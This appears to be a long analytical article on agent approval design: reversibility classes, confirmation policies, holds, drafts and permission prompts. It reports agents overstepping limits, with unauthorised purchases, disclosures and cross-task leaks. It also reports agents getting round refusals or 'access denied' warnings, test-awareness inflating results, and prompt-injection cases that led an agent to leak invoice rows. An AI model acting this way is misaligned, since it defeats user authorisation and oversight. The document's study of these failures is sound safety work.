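Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its user would soon stop reading the questions. OpenAI doesn't report how many unnecessary questions the agents asked in either of its confirmation tests.

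OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's errors by about 90%. It doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure is close to Operator's 92% recall, the share of actions requiring confirmation for which it asked. If all the errors involved such actions, users would have had to catch 98% of the mistakes Operator showed them to achieve that reduction. Under the same assumption, catching only 59.6%, as participants did in Yan's study, would reduce the risk by 55%, and catching 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would reduce it by 13%.

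### GPT-6 Astra and the confirmation policy

OpenAI's more recent tests measure what an agent ends up doing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. It ran the models with and without a "confirmation policy", written instructions on when to pause for the user's approval.

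The table compares Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are the percentages of cases with each bad outcome.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
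| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the policy, the overall rate and unauthorised transactions both fell by 82% from Sol to Astra. But users get the policy by default, so the two columns on the right are closer to what they experience. There the overall rate fell by about 63%, from 8.0% to 3.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell by 42%.

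The policy alone reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions about as much as replacing Sol with Astra did. Sol could evidently stop before most purchases when given written instructions to do so. Astra was already cautious without them, so there were fewer unauthorised transactions for the policy to prevent.

The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of sending data to the wrong place, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. This may be because an agent has to recognise a disclosure before it can ask about it. For example, it may attach a spreadsheet without noticing the salaries on the second sheet. A trash folder or backup can often repair destructive actions, but Astra took none in this test, so its remaining errors are largely ones that an undo repairs poorly.

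These rates don't predict how often an agent will make mistakes in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes. The comparison also starts from a model with a known weakness, since OpenAI had found in separate coding tests that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Astra also seems to notice more often than Sol that it is being tested. On a set of simulated coding tasks, its written reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for Sol. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its test results will look better than its behaviour in ordinary use.

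OpenAI's categories have also changed in emphasis. The Operator card considered how easily someone could reverse a bad result. The Astra tests sort outcomes by type, and for transactions and messages they check whether the agent had authority to act. An unauthorised order counts as a failure even if the shop accepts returns.

### What an agent does after a refusal

Pausing for approval is of little use if the agent then tries to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, in which a second model examines certain commands and can block them. Each test began just after a refusal. The agent could stop or look for a safer method, but it failed if it tried something similar again or exploited a gap in the review system. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol failed in 5% of cases, mostly by retrying similar commands. Astra did not try to get around the refusal.

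Astra did worse when the obstacle was a warning in the software it was using, such as an "access denied" message. It looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off the other safeguards that might have stopped the agent. Still, an agent that treats a warning as an obstacle could carry out an action it should have asked about first.

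### Personal agents that keep working

Approval is harder to manage when an agent works for days. In late September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called dots, which run on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work and contacts people through channels such as email, text message and Slack. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots because they often act without a new request from the user. The system card reports test results but doesn't reproduce the policy.

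In early tests, people who tried to trick the agents found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy and reports that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. In some of those scenarios, the user had told the agent never to ask permission. That instruction may save the user time on routine work, but it can also help an attacker who gets the agent to read a malicious email.

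In 49 trials, OpenAI changed something halfway through a task, for instance by withdrawing or narrowing the agent's permission. The agents responded correctly in 45, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. The other four trials were partly ambiguous.

The agents had more trouble carrying the right limits from one task to the next. OpenAI gave them a first task, five or ten related tasks and then a final one, often changing what they were authorised to do without telling them. They had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. Moderate violations occurred in 8.6% of trials with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. None were severe. OpenAI's examples of moderate violations are editing a shared document and carrying information from one task into an unrelated one.

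A user could usually reverse the edit through version history. Information the agent carried into another task may be harder to contain. If the agent uses one client's budget from Monday's task in a proposal for another client on Thursday, it may send the proposal without recognising that it should ask about using the budget.

### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 998,481 tool calls from companies and developers who use Anthropic's models in their own software. A tool call is a single step, such as reading a file, running a program or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

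Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action and leaves the precise definition to an appendix. Such an email is both nominally and practically irreversible, since the sender usually can't recall it from another company's mailbox. The example doesn't show whether the study counted an order from a shop with a returns policy, or a file in a trash folder, as reversible. If it did, the other 99.2% of calls may include many that leave substantial losses even after they are reversed.

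Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls. The researchers compared its classifications with internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting customers' data themselves. Claude had the instructions and conversation that led up to each call, but Anthropic couldn't link separate calls into whole sessions or always tell whether an action was real. A trade might have been a simulation, for example, and some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests.

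Counting irreversible actions as a share of tool calls can also make them seem rarer than they are for a user. An agent may read dozens of pages and files before it sends one email. If a task takes 50 calls and each has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of such tasks will include at least one irreversible call. This is only an illustration, since real irreversible actions are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Software development made up nearly half of the calls, and an agent that mainly handles correspondence would presumably send far more messages than one that writes software.

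Claude also scored the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored only 1.7, although most reminders can't be unsent once people have read them. Showing patients' medical records to users who requested them scored 4.4, although it doesn't change any record. An agent that paused only before irreversible changes to data wouldn't pause before showing the records, where any harm would come from who sees them.

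Anthropic estimates that 80% of the calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls in the simplest tasks to 67% in the most complex.

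### Users who turn approval off

In the same study, Claude Code users turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without approval for each action, more often as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. At the time, the software asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the increase may come from users who took a while to find and change the setting.

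Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and hands control back. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary. They may also be giving it harder tasks that need more correction.

Interrupting works well in programming, where a user can often stop a bad series of edits halfway and restore the earlier files. It doesn't help once the agent has sent an email, or while the user is asleep. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review, so people may supervise agents differently in other fields.

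Claude Code also stops on its own initiative. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before an action. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

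These figures cover late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic made its automated check the default. Users who had switched off approval now have that check, and those who used to approve each action are asked far less often.

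## Choosing which notion of irreversibility triggers a pause

OpenAI's guide has agents ask before subscribing to notifications, which anyone can cancel in a click or two, but not before uploading a file on a clear instruction. A developer who wants a more consistent policy has to decide what "irreversible" means. The agent could ask before acting:

1. only if no undo exists;
2. if anything persists after the undo;
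3. if an outsider learns or receives something;
4. if the expected loss passes a threshold.

### Four rules applied to five actions

Suppose an agent is about to do five things for its user. It will email a client through Gmail, which will hold the message for 30 seconds while nobody is watching. It will buy shoes from a shop that accepts returns and already has her address. It will also move a private file to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days, publish a post on her public account, and share a folder of building plans with an outside contractor.

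For the fourth rule, the earlier invented estimates were that asking costs $0.50 and saves $3.14 for the email, $1.21 for the shoes and $0.28 for the file. Suppose also that 3% of posts are mistakes, that the user notices half of these in time, and that a mistaken post costs her $80 if she deletes it and $100 if she doesn't. The expected loss is then 0.03 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 100), or $2.70, and asking would save $2.16. If 2% of shared folders are mistakes, each costing $10 if she withdraws access and $40 if she doesn't, asking would save $0.40.

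| Action | No undo exists | Anything persists after the undo | An outsider learns or receives something | Expected loss passes a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | proceed | proceed | ask | ask |
| Buy shoes | proceed | ask | proceed | ask |
| Trash a file | proceed | proceed | proceed | proceed |
| Publish a post | proceed | ask | ask | ask |
| Share a folder | proceed | ask | ask | proceed |

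The rule in the first column never makes the agent ask, because every action has some form of undo, even if the email's lasts only 30 seconds. Each of the other rules makes it ask three times, but they all give the same result only for the post and the file.

Asking the user only when no undo exists makes more sense if the developer controls the undo. *irredux*, an open-source add-on for Claude Code, copies the user's working files before the agent acts and prompts only when a snapshot couldn't reverse the action. In its example, when the agent deletes a folder, the add-on lists the command's reversibility as "unknown" but doesn't prompt, because it has a snapshot. Restoring a snapshot doesn't require a shop's cooperation. A snapshot can't retrieve an email, so the user would still get a prompt before the agent sent one.

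If the agent asks only when something would persist after an undo, it may send the email without asking, because nothing persists if the user cancels during the hold. Yet the email is the action with the highest expected loss. A developer could fix this by counting only an undo that will still be available when somebody is likely to notice the mistake. The rule can also make the agent ask too often, because some trace nearly always persists. Restoring the file takes the user a minute and may leave an entry in an activity log. If those count, the agent has to ask about the file too. To exclude them, the developer has to set a minimum size for what persists, which already requires estimating losses.

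The disclosure rule is easier to apply, since an agent can usually list who will receive information without estimating probabilities. But it ignores money, so an agent following it could buy a $2,000 sofa without asking if the shop learned nothing new about the user. The rule also needs a limit on what counts as disclosure, because every order gives a shop some information. In the table, the details needed to serve an existing customer don't count.

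The expected-loss rule lets the agent share the building plans but would stop it from sharing a payroll folder. If a mistake with that folder cost $2,000, or $1,500 after the user withdrew access, the expected loss would be $35. The agent therefore has to know what is in the folder, and someone has to supply the estimates.

### The classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi combine parts of these rules in a five-class scale. Each class comes with a suggested policy:

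| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | the action changes nothing outside the agent | act alone |
| R1, restorable | the earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | a known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | ask, or use a budget the user approved in advance |
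| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | never act alone |

The most severe effect of an action determines its class. Trashing the private file is R1 and buying the shoes is R2. Changing who has access to something is normally R3, but sharing the folder also delivers its contents to an outside contractor, so it is R4, like the email and the post. The agent can take these three actions only with the user's explicit authorisation.

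The software that accompanies the scale asks for approval for actions rated R2 or higher and leaves existing permission rules in force for R0 and R1. It treats unrecognised tools as R4. A developer can lower the class of a file edit to R1 by having the system save a copy first, but the agent may treat the edit as R1 only after the system has confirmed the copy. No such arrangement can lower the class of a disclosure.

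The scale therefore depends on the earlier distinction between intended disclosures, which are always R4, and incidental notifications, which don't affect a change's class.

A calendar invitation is a test case for this distinction. Suppose an agent creates an event in the user's calendar. That is R1, because the agent can delete it. The agent then adds a client as a guest, and the calendar program emails him an invitation. This seems to be R4, because the purpose of inviting somebody is to tell him about the event, although it could also count as an edit to a guest list with a notification as a side effect. Moving the event to a later time is R1 again, even though the client gets another email.

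Now suppose the agent adds "We can go down to $9,000" to the event's description. The edit is R1 because the agent can delete the note, but the program may already have sent the text to the client. An attacker who controlled the agent through a malicious web page could extract information the same way.

A developer could close this gap by making the class depend on what the agent changes. If an event has outside guests, a new time or room could stay in R1, while a new guest or any new text would be R4. Waghmare and Sufi's scale allows such conditions. They recommend defining the safe cases narrowly instead of looking for signs of danger, so a type of edit nobody had considered would keep the stricter class.

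### Does a strict rule make almost everything irreversible?

One objection to strict conditions for restoration is that hardly any action can meet them. Waghmare and Sufi's own review gives this some support. With AI assistance, they drafted a registry that assigns classes to 536 agent tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, rating 148 and leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower.

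| Class | Tools in the sample, draft registry | Tools after the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 29 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 2 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 26 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 26 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 65 |
| Undecided | 0 | 2 |

The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so its totals don't represent the whole registry. If the review had reclassified the remaining tools in each class in the same proportions, about 31% of the registry would be R4, compared with 21% in the draft. Among tools that change anything, about 65% would be irreversible and fewer than 2% restorable, so the policy "act, then tell the user" would apply to almost none of them.

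The results are less discouraging for practical reversibility. Of the 30 tools that left R1, 15 moved only to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. At R2, a known further action can put things right at a limited cost, so many of those 15 tools' actions may be practically reversible even though nobody can restore the original state exactly.

The review is weak evidence about which classes are correct. Sufi, who coauthored the scale, supplied only nine of the ratings individually, with explanations. For the other 139, Sufi approved batches of ratings that an AI model had proposed. The model made mistakes, such as rating a browser search tool as having no effect because it did not account for an option that saves the results to a file. The shift towards R4 may therefore partly reflect the model's cautious ratings. Waghmare and Sufi had proposed comparing three people's ratings, but they have no independent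 second set.

People may agree more readily on a simpler question, which is whether a tool affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. For the study of permission rules discussed earlier, Yan had three people independently label 120 tools, using only each tool's name, description and input format. Their agreement on this question was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

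That label is broader than disclosure because it includes spending, but it suggests that reviewers can consistently apply a test based on outside effects. An AI model was less consistent, changing its answer to the same question for five of the ten difficult tools that Yan had it label ten times each.

### How often the agent would stop

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how often different rules would interrupt ordinary work. They counted the steps at which each rule would have required approval in 1,209 recorded runs where nobody was attacking the agent. The high-severity rule covers only actions considered especially serious, and the read/write rule covers any action that changes data.

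The session guard applies the five classes with one addition. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every step that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Rule | Approval points in 1,209 benign runs | Average per run | Attack actions stopped, of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity | 1,087 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Read/write | 1,895 | 1.57 | 18 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 1.57 | 29 |

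The last column comes from separate runs with planted malicious instructions, in which the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard stops 11 more attacks than the read/write rule only if a visit to a web page counts as a possible way of leaking data. If such visits count as ordinary reading, both stop 18 attacks.

The classes saved no interruptions compared with asking before every change. Waghmare and Sufi had expected them to reduce the burden, but report that the results don't support this. Saving copies of files first removed only one approval point, because only one file edit in the benign runs qualified. The high-severity rule needed about 43% fewer approvals than the guard, but missed 20 of the 29 attack actions.

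These figures may not carry over to a personal assistant. About 92% of the benign runs were simulated customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecom company, where much of the work is changing bookings, orders and accounts. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The replay also couldn't show whether users would have approved the actions or how the agent would have continued after a refusal. It included no user-approved budget for R2 actions, though such a budget might have prevented some of the interruptions.

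### Scores instead of classes

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the classes with a score between 0 and 1 for how recoverable an action is. Someone first describes by hand how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent makes a change, the software searches these descriptions for a way back and scores it as follows:

- If an exact inverse exists, the score is w, the author's confidence in the description.
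- If the action can be reversed only under some condition, the score is w when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- If a further action compensates for it at a loss, the score is w × (1 − loss).
- If it uses up something irreplaceable or has an outside effect, such as sending a message, the score is 0.

A sequence of actions gets the score of its least recoverable step, and the software blocks anything that scores below 0.80. Suppose the author is 90% confident that a customer can change a flight back, and sets the loss at 0.05 to allow for a small fare difference. The score is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, so the agent may proceed. If the loss is 0.15, the score falls to 0.765 and the software blocks the change.

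The scores are less precise than they look because they depend on a few numbers chosen in advance. Among 979 approved plans, Kang and colleagues found only four different scores. The cutoff also matters a great deal in some fields. In a test with recorded airline decisions, 37% of the decisions had at least one option that passed at a cutoff of 0.80, while all of them did at 0.50.

Kang and colleagues tested the method with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average task success rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, the average success of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

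The software most often stopped that model from returning or exchanging delivered goods, because those actions had outside effects. A return is the usual way to undo a purchase, so software meant to prevent irreversible mistakes was blocking a common way to fix them. Kang and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the poor retail results, since customers may have legitimately requested the returns.

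Even the airline improvement may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test, the software accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so it blocked nearly every change, yet task success rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 with the full method. Stopping a weak model from changing anything may prevent many of its errors. The study also measured completed tasks instead of prevented harm. Its main comparison blocked actions without letting the user approve them, though a customer who had requested a return would presumably have approved it.

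Zhai and colleagues use their reversibility classes to decide what to repair after a user changes her mind. This explains why they call a sent email compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 and Kang and colleagues give it a score of 0. If an invitation describes an indoor dinner and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue, a correction may be all the new plan needs, but that doesn't mean the agent should have sent the invitation without asking.

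When a user revises a request, the method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new version. It keeps the work before that point, undoes or compensates for what came after, and makes a new plan. In 1,008 runs comparing several methods on simulated tasks, it discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for an agent that started over. An AI judge rated the two agents' results 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An agent that ignored the change scored 1.99.

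The available tools limited how well the method worked. It scored 3.70 when every tool was read-only or exactly reversible, but about 2.9 when at most half were. A tool's reversibility class may therefore help an agent recover even if it is too coarse for deciding whether the agent should ask.

### Too many questions

Every rule that makes an agent ask more often risks making its user less attentive. Of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and only 47.7% believed they read them carefully. These figures are self-reported, so actual attention may be lower. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

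In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, users had to approve every action covered by a permission setting and could not do so in advance.

Better questions can partly make up for this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to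 refuse, and a list of approved recipients wouldn't block the file.

The researchers had 80 volunteers judge requests like this, with 20 people using each of four kinds of prompt. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
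| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gap between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even the best prompt let nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests through, and it took twice as long as the simplest one. With the session guard's 1.57 questions per run, users would spend about 52 seconds answering. That may be acceptable for a payment, but hardly for every file an agent renames.

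A user can also approve a plan instead of each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. For example, she might approve "Compare three hotels, then book the cheapest with free cancellation." This works if the plan lists the consequences that matter. She can't tell from "Arrange my trip" whether the agent will send her passport details to a hotel.

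### Severity is a separate question

An email that says "Thanks, received" is irreversible but harmless. Ordering 400 office chairs from a shop that accepts returns is compensable, but it could block a company's reception area and tie up its cash for weeks. A hospital can restore a nurse's access to patient records in seconds, but removing it at the wrong moment could injure somebody. If the hospital's system let an agent restore the access itself, an agent that considered only reversibility would take more care over the email than over ordering the chairs or removing the access.

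Waghmare and Sufi accept this point and say that their classes don't replace limits based on severity or authorisation. The expected-loss rule includes severity, which is a strong reason to prefer it where estimates are possible. Where they aren't, a developer could set separate limits on reversibility and severity. For example, an agent might make purchases without asking only if the user can return the goods and the total is below $100.

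A scale based on undoing changes also fails to account for the risk of reading data. An agent that reads private messages changes nothing, so the action is R0. Yet 61.7% of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* would never give an agent access to sensitive data, while only 23.4% would never let it delete anything. The session guard partly addresses this risk by restricting sending more tightly once the agent has read some data, but by then the agent's provider may already have the messages.

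### Accepting a cost in advance

A user may prefer paying return postage on an occasional mistake to answering a question about every order. Waghmare and Sufi allow for this in R2, where an agent may act within a budget the user has already approved.

Suppose she allows $45 for undoing mistaken purchases, and returning a pair of shoes costs $15. The agent could reserve the full $15 for each order until she confirms she is keeping the shoes. It could then have three orders open at once before it had to ask. Or it could count only the average return cost per order, which is $0.75 if 5% of orders are mistakes, and the budget would cover 60 orders. But if the agent has the wrong shoe size on file, all 60 will be wrong, and returning them will cost $900.

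The budget also needs a limit on total spending, since a user who misses the return period loses the price of the shoes as well as the postage. *revoco*, a small open-source project, combines such limits. In its example, a finance chief lets an agent pay invoices and update supplier records, but only through actions the company can reverse, and with caps on risk and amount.

Users may be reluctant to commit themselves in advance. Yan had 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9, from 18 for people who had to approve every action. But when the agent asked about something outside its task, participants with standing rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the other group. Overall, the share of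 the agent's overreach that they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

The study doesn't establish why, because the two groups differed in several ways and Yan recruited some participants specifically for the group with standing rules. It also didn't test budgets. The spending rule had no amount, so a participant who would accept a $12 insurance policy but not a $25 lounge pass couldn't say so in advance. A budget might be easier to commit to than a choice between "allow" and "never".

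### Costs that fall on other people

The user can accept her own losses in advance, but she can't accept other people's on their behalf. When she returns a pair of shoes, the shop may lose the original delivery charge, staff time and part of the resale value. Under R2, the remaining difference only has to be acceptable to the person or organisation the agent acts for, so the shop's loss doesn't affect how the return is classed.

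Including the shop's cost can change the decision. Suppose the agent orders the wrong shoes only 2% of the time, and the other estimates stay the same. The user's expected loss is $0.60, and asking would save $0.48, slightly less than the $0.50 it costs. If each return also costs the shop $25, the combined expected loss is $1.03. Asking would then save $0.83, so the agent should ask.

A shop that advertises free returns has arguably accepted the cost of returns and included it in its prices. An EU shop has to accept returns within the legal period. But neither has agreed to an agent that orders carelessly because returns are easy. If many agents ordered this way, shops would probably raise prices or tighten their voluntary policies for everyone.

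People whose information an agent discloses have usually agreed to even less. If an agent shares a folder that contains employees' medical notes, the user may think the risk is worth taking, but the employees bear most of it. An approval pause doesn't solve this, because the agent asks only the user. A developer may therefore need a fixed limit that the user can't waive, such as never sending other people's medical information to a new recipient. Waghmare and Sufi's ban on lowering the class of a disclosure helps because it stops users from covering disclosures with a budget, but they can still approve each one.

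### Watching instead of approving

Some users would rather watch an agent and step in when it goes wrong than approve each action. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working, and 52.3% said they check the results afterwards. Watching gives users more context than a single approval prompt does, because they can see where a series of steps is heading.

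Watching suits actions in R1 particularly well, since the agent can tell the user what it has done and reverse it if she objects. Objecting early still helps. In simulations by Zhai and colleagues, an agent discarded no completed work if the user revised her request before the first compensable or irreversible action, but discarded an average of 2.1 completed actions if she revised it after the last such action.

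Like the Claude Code users described earlier, these practitioners mostly supervise software development. Watching the agent protects a user less when it handles her email, because the client may already be reading the message by the time she spots a wrong address in the agent's log.

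## Using delays, drafts and prompt disclosure instead of approval

A user who watches her agent send email could stop more mistakes if the software held each message for an hour and alerted her at the start of that hour. Developers can often change an action in this way so that a mistake does less harm, which gives the agent less reason to ask for approval first. These changes have drawbacks, and many of them fail when the user doesn't respond in time.

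### A one-hour hold with an alert

A hold for an absent user could work like this:

1. The agent writes the email, and the software puts it in a queue.
2. The software sends an alert to her phone with the recipient, the text and a "Stop" button.
3. If she presses the button, the email becomes a draft. Otherwise it goes out after an hour.

In the invented email case, a 30-second hold with nobody watching left an expected loss of $3.92. If the longer hold and the alert raise the chance that she notices a mistake in time from 2% to 90%, the expected loss falls to $0.40, as calculated earlier. That is less than the $0.50 cost of asking, so the agent can send the email without asking.

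The 90% is optimistic because she has to see the alert and also recognise the mistake. If she sees 95% of alerts in time and recognises 80% of mistakes, she stops 76% of them, and the expected loss is $0.96. With an approval pause, she would still approve a fifth of the mistakes, for an expected loss of $0.78, and answering would cost another $0.50, bringing the total to $1.28. The hold is better only if the alert and the delay together cost less than $0.32 per email. They may cost more if she reads every alert as carefully as she would read an approval question.

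The delay also holds up every correct message. In the Yahoo Mail data, half of all replies came within 47 minutes, so an agent with a one-hour hold would answer more slowly than most people. If a supplier's offer expires at 10:30, a reply written at 10:00 would arrive too late.

A fixed delay can also end at the wrong moment. The user in the earlier example was in a meeting from 9:00 to 10:00 with her phone in her bag, so a one-hour hold starting at 9:00 would have ended just as she took the phone out. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), a survey of software in which people and agents analyse data together, also lists delays that the agent calculates and delays that last until another party acknowledges the action. A delay calculated from the user's calendar could end 15 minutes after her meeting. Waiting until she acknowledges the alert would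 be safer but would turn the hold back into an approval pause.

Some mail programs already offer a long enough hold. Microsoft explains that a rule in classic Outlook for Windows can delay all sent mail by up to 120 minutes, with exceptions the user chooses. The longest delay listed in Microsoft's *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac* is 120 seconds. The developer would still have to add the alert. Classic Outlook must be online to send a message scheduled for later, so if the user closes her laptop, the message may be sent hours late.

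### Drafts and unanswered requests

An agent can also write an email and leave it as a draft for the user to send. Nylas, which sells software that connects programs to mailboxes, describes email agents that stop at a draft so a person reads every reply. It recommends sending without review only for narrow, low-stakes messages such as order confirmations.

If the user does nothing, a held email is sent, while a draft stays unsent. If nobody will look at the email today, sending it carries a 2% chance of losing $200, an expected loss of $4. Keeping it as a draft avoids that loss but delays an email that has a 98% chance of being correct. A draft is therefore better if the delay would cost the user less than about $4. Delaying a thank-you note probably costs less than that, but delaying a reply that secures a discount may cost far more.

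Drafts take up the user's time because she has to open and send each one. They can also become wrong before she sends them. For example, a message written on Monday that ends "See you tomorrow" is wrong if she doesn't find it until Wednesday.

Some agents go ahead if the user doesn't respond. Jules, Google's coding agent, shows the user a plan before it writes any code. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if the user leaves the page, Jules eventually approves the plan itself. Since January 2026, a second agent has reviewed the plans that no person has to approve, and Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failures. That figure doesn't measure how many of the plans users would have refused. The timer is reasonable for code that the user can inspect before using it, but the same timer on a purchase would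 charge a user who was away and hadn't approved it.

Software can also record a user's silence as a decision. In the forum post *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user of the coding program Cursor describes requesting a planning step, then switching to another task. No notification arrived, and the agent later reported that the user had rejected the step. Another user reports in *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing* that an ignored request disappeared and the agent carried on without planning. Two complaints can't show how common the problem is, but a developer can avoid it by recording "no answer" separately from "yes" and "no".

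*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, lets an agent continue with other tasks while it waits for approval. The system saves the full details of the pending action and sends them to the approver. If the approver agrees, the system carries out the action with the saved details. An offer can expire or change before approval, so a purchase still needs the second check described earlier.

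### Provisional bookings and saved copies

For a hotel room, the agent can choose a rate with free cancellation, tell the user the deadline, and remind her a day before. It should also tell her whether it will keep or cancel the room if she doesn't reply.

Booking a flexible rate to avoid asking the user a question is often expensive. Suppose a room costs $150 without a refund and $162 with free cancellation. The flexible rate saves money on average only if the user has more than a 7.4% chance (12/162) of canceling in time. If 5% of the agent's bookings are mistakes and her plans are otherwise firm, asking her is cheaper if the question costs 50 cents. But if she is asleep and only one room is left, paying the extra $12 lets her decide in the morning.

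This method fails if the deadline passes unnoticed. If a hotel in Tokyo allows cancellation until 18:00 local time, the deadline in Paris is 10:00 or 11:00, depending on the season. An agent that reserves three rooms to keep the user's options open must remember to cancel two, and until it does, other guests can't book them. It must also check that the money has come back, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a booking page may show a change even though the airline's systems haven't processed the refund.

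The agent's software can save a copy of files and settings before each change, as *irredux* does. *Parallax* (2026) describes a similar system that also covers settings and databases. Both require human approval for irreversible actions outside the system.

A developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, where its programs can reach only certain files and services. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox protects the user only if the developer has set its boundaries correctly.

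Saved copies take up storage and can defeat the purpose of a deletion. If a user tells an agent to delete a former employee's medical notes, the notes remain in the saved copy. The software therefore needs to delete its copies on a set date, or immediately when the user wants the information gone. Restoring an old version can also erase a colleague's later work, as the file tests showed.

### One approval for several actions

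An agent can also ask about similar actions at once, as in the earlier example of 200 old files. It could list the most recently opened files first and let the user take any she wants to keep off the list. But the agent can't act until the list is complete, and she may overlook an important file if the list is long.

The agent should ask such a question early if later steps depend on the answer. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, checks during a task reduced completion time by about 29% when the agent made its error early and by about 2% when the error came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The average check took 38% less time than a single check at the end because participants had fewer steps to review.

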